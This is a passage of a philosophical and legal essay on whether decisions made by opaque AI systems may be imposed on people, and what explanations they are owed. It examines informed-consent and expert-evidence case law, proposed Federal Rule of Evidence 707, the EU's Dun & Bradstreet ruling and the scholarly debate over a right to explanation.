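So the argument needs a further premise about when officials may act on what they believe. The dinner example suggests that being justified in believing a decision correct does not by itself entitle them to impose it, though the argument would need nothing more if it did. A more plausible premise is that they may impose such a decision if the person affected can also find out what it rests on and dispute it. Defenders of the precedent would then have to show that people can do this when the source is opaque.

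Some philosophers defend conditions of this kind. According to MINT Research's summary in *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties.

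The objection is easy to overstate, because decisions based on expert judgment are also imposed on people. Courts convict people partly on the testimony of forensic chemists, and councils close bridges based on engineers' assessments. These are better precedents for imposed decisions than a patient's trust in a specialist, but they have their own conditions.

### What a doctor has to disclose

The law sets conditions even on expert advice. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled on what doctors must tell patients before treating them. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies large, and she had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she thought serious harm was very unlikely and that women told about it would ask for a caesarean.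 The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Narrow exceptions apply, for instance when a patient is unconscious and needs urgent treatment.

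This leaves much unexplained. Montgomery needed to know that the risk was about one in ten and that she could have a caesarean, but not how researchers had arrived at the figure. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court added that doctors' professional judgment determines which alternatives count as reasonable. A patient may therefore never hear about an option that her doctor ruled out on medical grounds she couldn't have followed.

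A doctor could meet the requirements of informed consent while using an opaque system. She could tell the patient how often it is wrong about people like him, what a biopsy involves and what might happen if he waits. So informed consent supports the argument from precedent when the system only gives advice. But this information protects the patient because he can say no, and the defendant can't refuse jail even if he learns the program's exact error rate.

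### What American courts require of experts

Courts impose decisions based on expert opinion every day, but they don't simply take the expert's word. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony rests on reliable methods before letting a jury hear it. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use and whether the field generally accepts it.

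In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals he had worked with. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different type of cancer. The Supreme Court held that judges may exclude an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so.

Under *Daubert*, judges should consider error rates, among other things. An opaque system with a well-measured error rate may do better on that point than an experienced doctor who has never counted her mistakes, even though the system's output can look like pure say-so. Under *Joiner*, the evidence must also bear on the case at hand. If developers tested a system only on adults and a lawyer offers its reading of a child's scan, the judge has much the same reason to object as with the mouse studies offered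 in the electrician's case.

Criminal defendants have a further protection. When Massachusetts tried Luis Melendez-Diaz for cocaine trafficking, prosecutors used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that the substance was cocaine. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the analysts were witnesses, so he had a right to question them in court. The certificates gave only the result, so he couldn't tell which tests the analysts had run or whether interpreting them had taken judgment.

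Melendez-Diaz and most jurors probably couldn't have followed the chemistry, but his lawyer could have hired another chemist who could. Layperson opacity is therefore much easier to reconcile with these rules than full opacity. If a fully opaque system had identified the cocaine, its developers could have testified about how they tested it, but no witness could have explained how it reached this result.

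### Proposed Rule 707

The standards for expert testimony apply when an expert witness relies on AI, but it isn't clear that they apply when a non-expert reports an AI system's conclusion. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

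Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would fill this gap by holding such evidence to the standard for expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the drafters gave the example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis. The judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 the responsible committee decided not to move forward yet and revised the text instead.

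Under the revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a party offering AI evidence without an expert witness at trial would still ordinarily have to provide an expert beforehand to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced it. According to an accompanying note, if nobody can explain the process, judges should usually find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

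The draft presumes against opaque systems but allows tested accuracy to rebut that presumption. This is close to London's position, except that the burden of persuasion falls on the party offering the evidence. The note compares such systems to human experts who testify from experience and must explain why that experience is a sufficient basis for their opinion. A radiologist who could say only that a scan "looks bad" would have trouble meeting that requirement.

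The draft would also have judges consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the other side can access it. The note still calls the inability to cross-examine an AI system "a concern", and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable because it came from a machine.

None of this is law, and the revised draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"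 the project.

Bellin would extend the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, and Bellin would apply the same restriction to AI output, with exceptions for evidence that deserves to be heard. Furman's committee doubted that the existing hearsay rule applies to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement.

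Even if courts adopted Rule 707, it wouldn't help the defendant with the risk score, because the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because the defendant could check the answers and records that went into the score, and it ruled that judges must not treat the score as decisive. A person can therefore have less protection against a machine's output when a judge sentences him to prison than when a company sues him for money.

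### A €10 phone contract

European law gives people additional rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the score Dun & Bradstreet showed her indicated very good credit.

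In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

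The main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision. Ramotti's *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age* makes a related distinction between "fishbowl transparency", which lets citizens see what an administration does, and "reasoned transparency", which lets them learn why. Access to a program's source code provides the first but not necessarily the second.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, a requirement that is harder for an opaque system to meet. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that what people want from such explanations may be difficult or impossible to get from automated systems.

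The court did suggest that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and an applicant gets 580. The lender tells her that she would have scored 610 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has in fact lived there for five, she can correct the lender's record. As with the pneumonia model, the lender can calculate the 610 by changing one fact and running the program again.

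But such a statement can be true and still leave out what matters most. The same applicant might also have scored 610 if she had been a man, and the lender has good reason not to mention that. This kind of explanation would protect her only if the lender reported every fact that made a substantial difference and a regulator could run the program to check.

This right applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing. A clerk who refused CK on a hunch would not have owed her the same explanation under this rule. European law therefore has a double standard for automated and human decisions, which needs a justification.

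### Planning and contesting

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The right to explanation* that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This interest is strongest in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. A bureaucracy that won't explain its decisions threatens this interest as much as an opaque algorithm does, so Vredenburgh's argument doesn't depend on treating machines differently.

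One of Vredenburgh's examples is an Australian program used to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The program would calculate her income as $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income and claimed benefits, and would bill her for repayment. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people like her could see what had gone wrong and dispute the debt without needing to know how the program had handled each case.

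Evidence of unfairness may not be an adequate substitute for an explanation, because people may not recognise it. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and kept failing to get low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, realised the test might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not have known the score was worth complaining about.

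In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people an outline of the rule behind a decision, the main reasons for that rule, and information about what people generally have to do to satisfy it, but not the full workings of the decision. Institutions should also provide free experts, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers. When the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, the right rules out opaque procedures if people have no opportunity to understand how to comply. Vredenburgh allows looser explanations for benefits that people compete for, such as jobs.

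### Expert findings behind ordinary rules

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that this demands more justification for certain automated decisions than we demand in similar areas of science policy. Officials constantly impose rules based on findings that the people affected can't follow, such as limits on pesticides, bans on building on land that might flood, and weight limits for bridges.

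Suppose engineers calculate that a bridge can safely carry 20 tonnes, and the council bans heavier lorries. The ban may ruin a local haulier who can't follow the calculation, but nobody thinks the council has to teach him enough engineering to follow it. Now suppose the figure came from an opaque AI system with an excellent record on similar bridges. His position hardly changes. He still knows the limit in advance and can buy lighter lorries. If the council fines him for a lorry that weighs 18 tonnes, he can still prove its weight. He can no longer hire an engineer to check the system's calculation, but he can hire one to examine its record or assess the bridge independently.

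Then suppose the council drops the limit and lets the system decide at a barrier which lorries may cross. This might be safer and let more lorries through. But the haulier can't plan his deliveries, and when the barrier stays down he can't tell whether the system has made a mistake. The rule itself is now opaque, not just the grounds for it.

The defendant's risk score is like the barrier. "Anyone who scores above seven stays in jail" is a rule of sorts, but nobody can learn from it how to avoid a high score or how to recognise one that should have been lower. So engineering limits are a good precedent for using opaque systems to set public rules, but not for using them to judge individuals.

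It therefore seems enough to explain the rule and the grounds for trusting the source when people can check the facts the rule refers to, like the weight of a lorry, and experts on their side can examine those grounds. A person judged by an individual score also needs to see the data about her, learn which data made a substantial difference, and be able to take her objection to someone with the power to change the result. Developers can get much of this information by testing an opaque system from outside.

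Karlan and Kugelberg think that cases where only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision are too rare to support a general right to one. They are probably right that there are often other ways to catch mistakes. An official could reconsider every disputed benefit claim without looking at the score, and would find many errors. But an audit showing that a program wrongly flags 5% of claims can't show a claimant that hers is one of them, and she may be the only person who knows that her records are wrong. Reconsidering her claim after a refusal also doesn't help her plan ahead.

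Jail is the hardest case, because an explanation may give the defendant nothing to correct or change. Suppose his score is high because he is 19 and has moved house four times. Both facts are true, and he can't do anything about either. He still has good reason to want the explanation, because his lawyer could then argue that a court shouldn't jail people for being young or for moving house. If nobody can find out what the score depends on, the lawyer can't make that argument, however accurate the program is.
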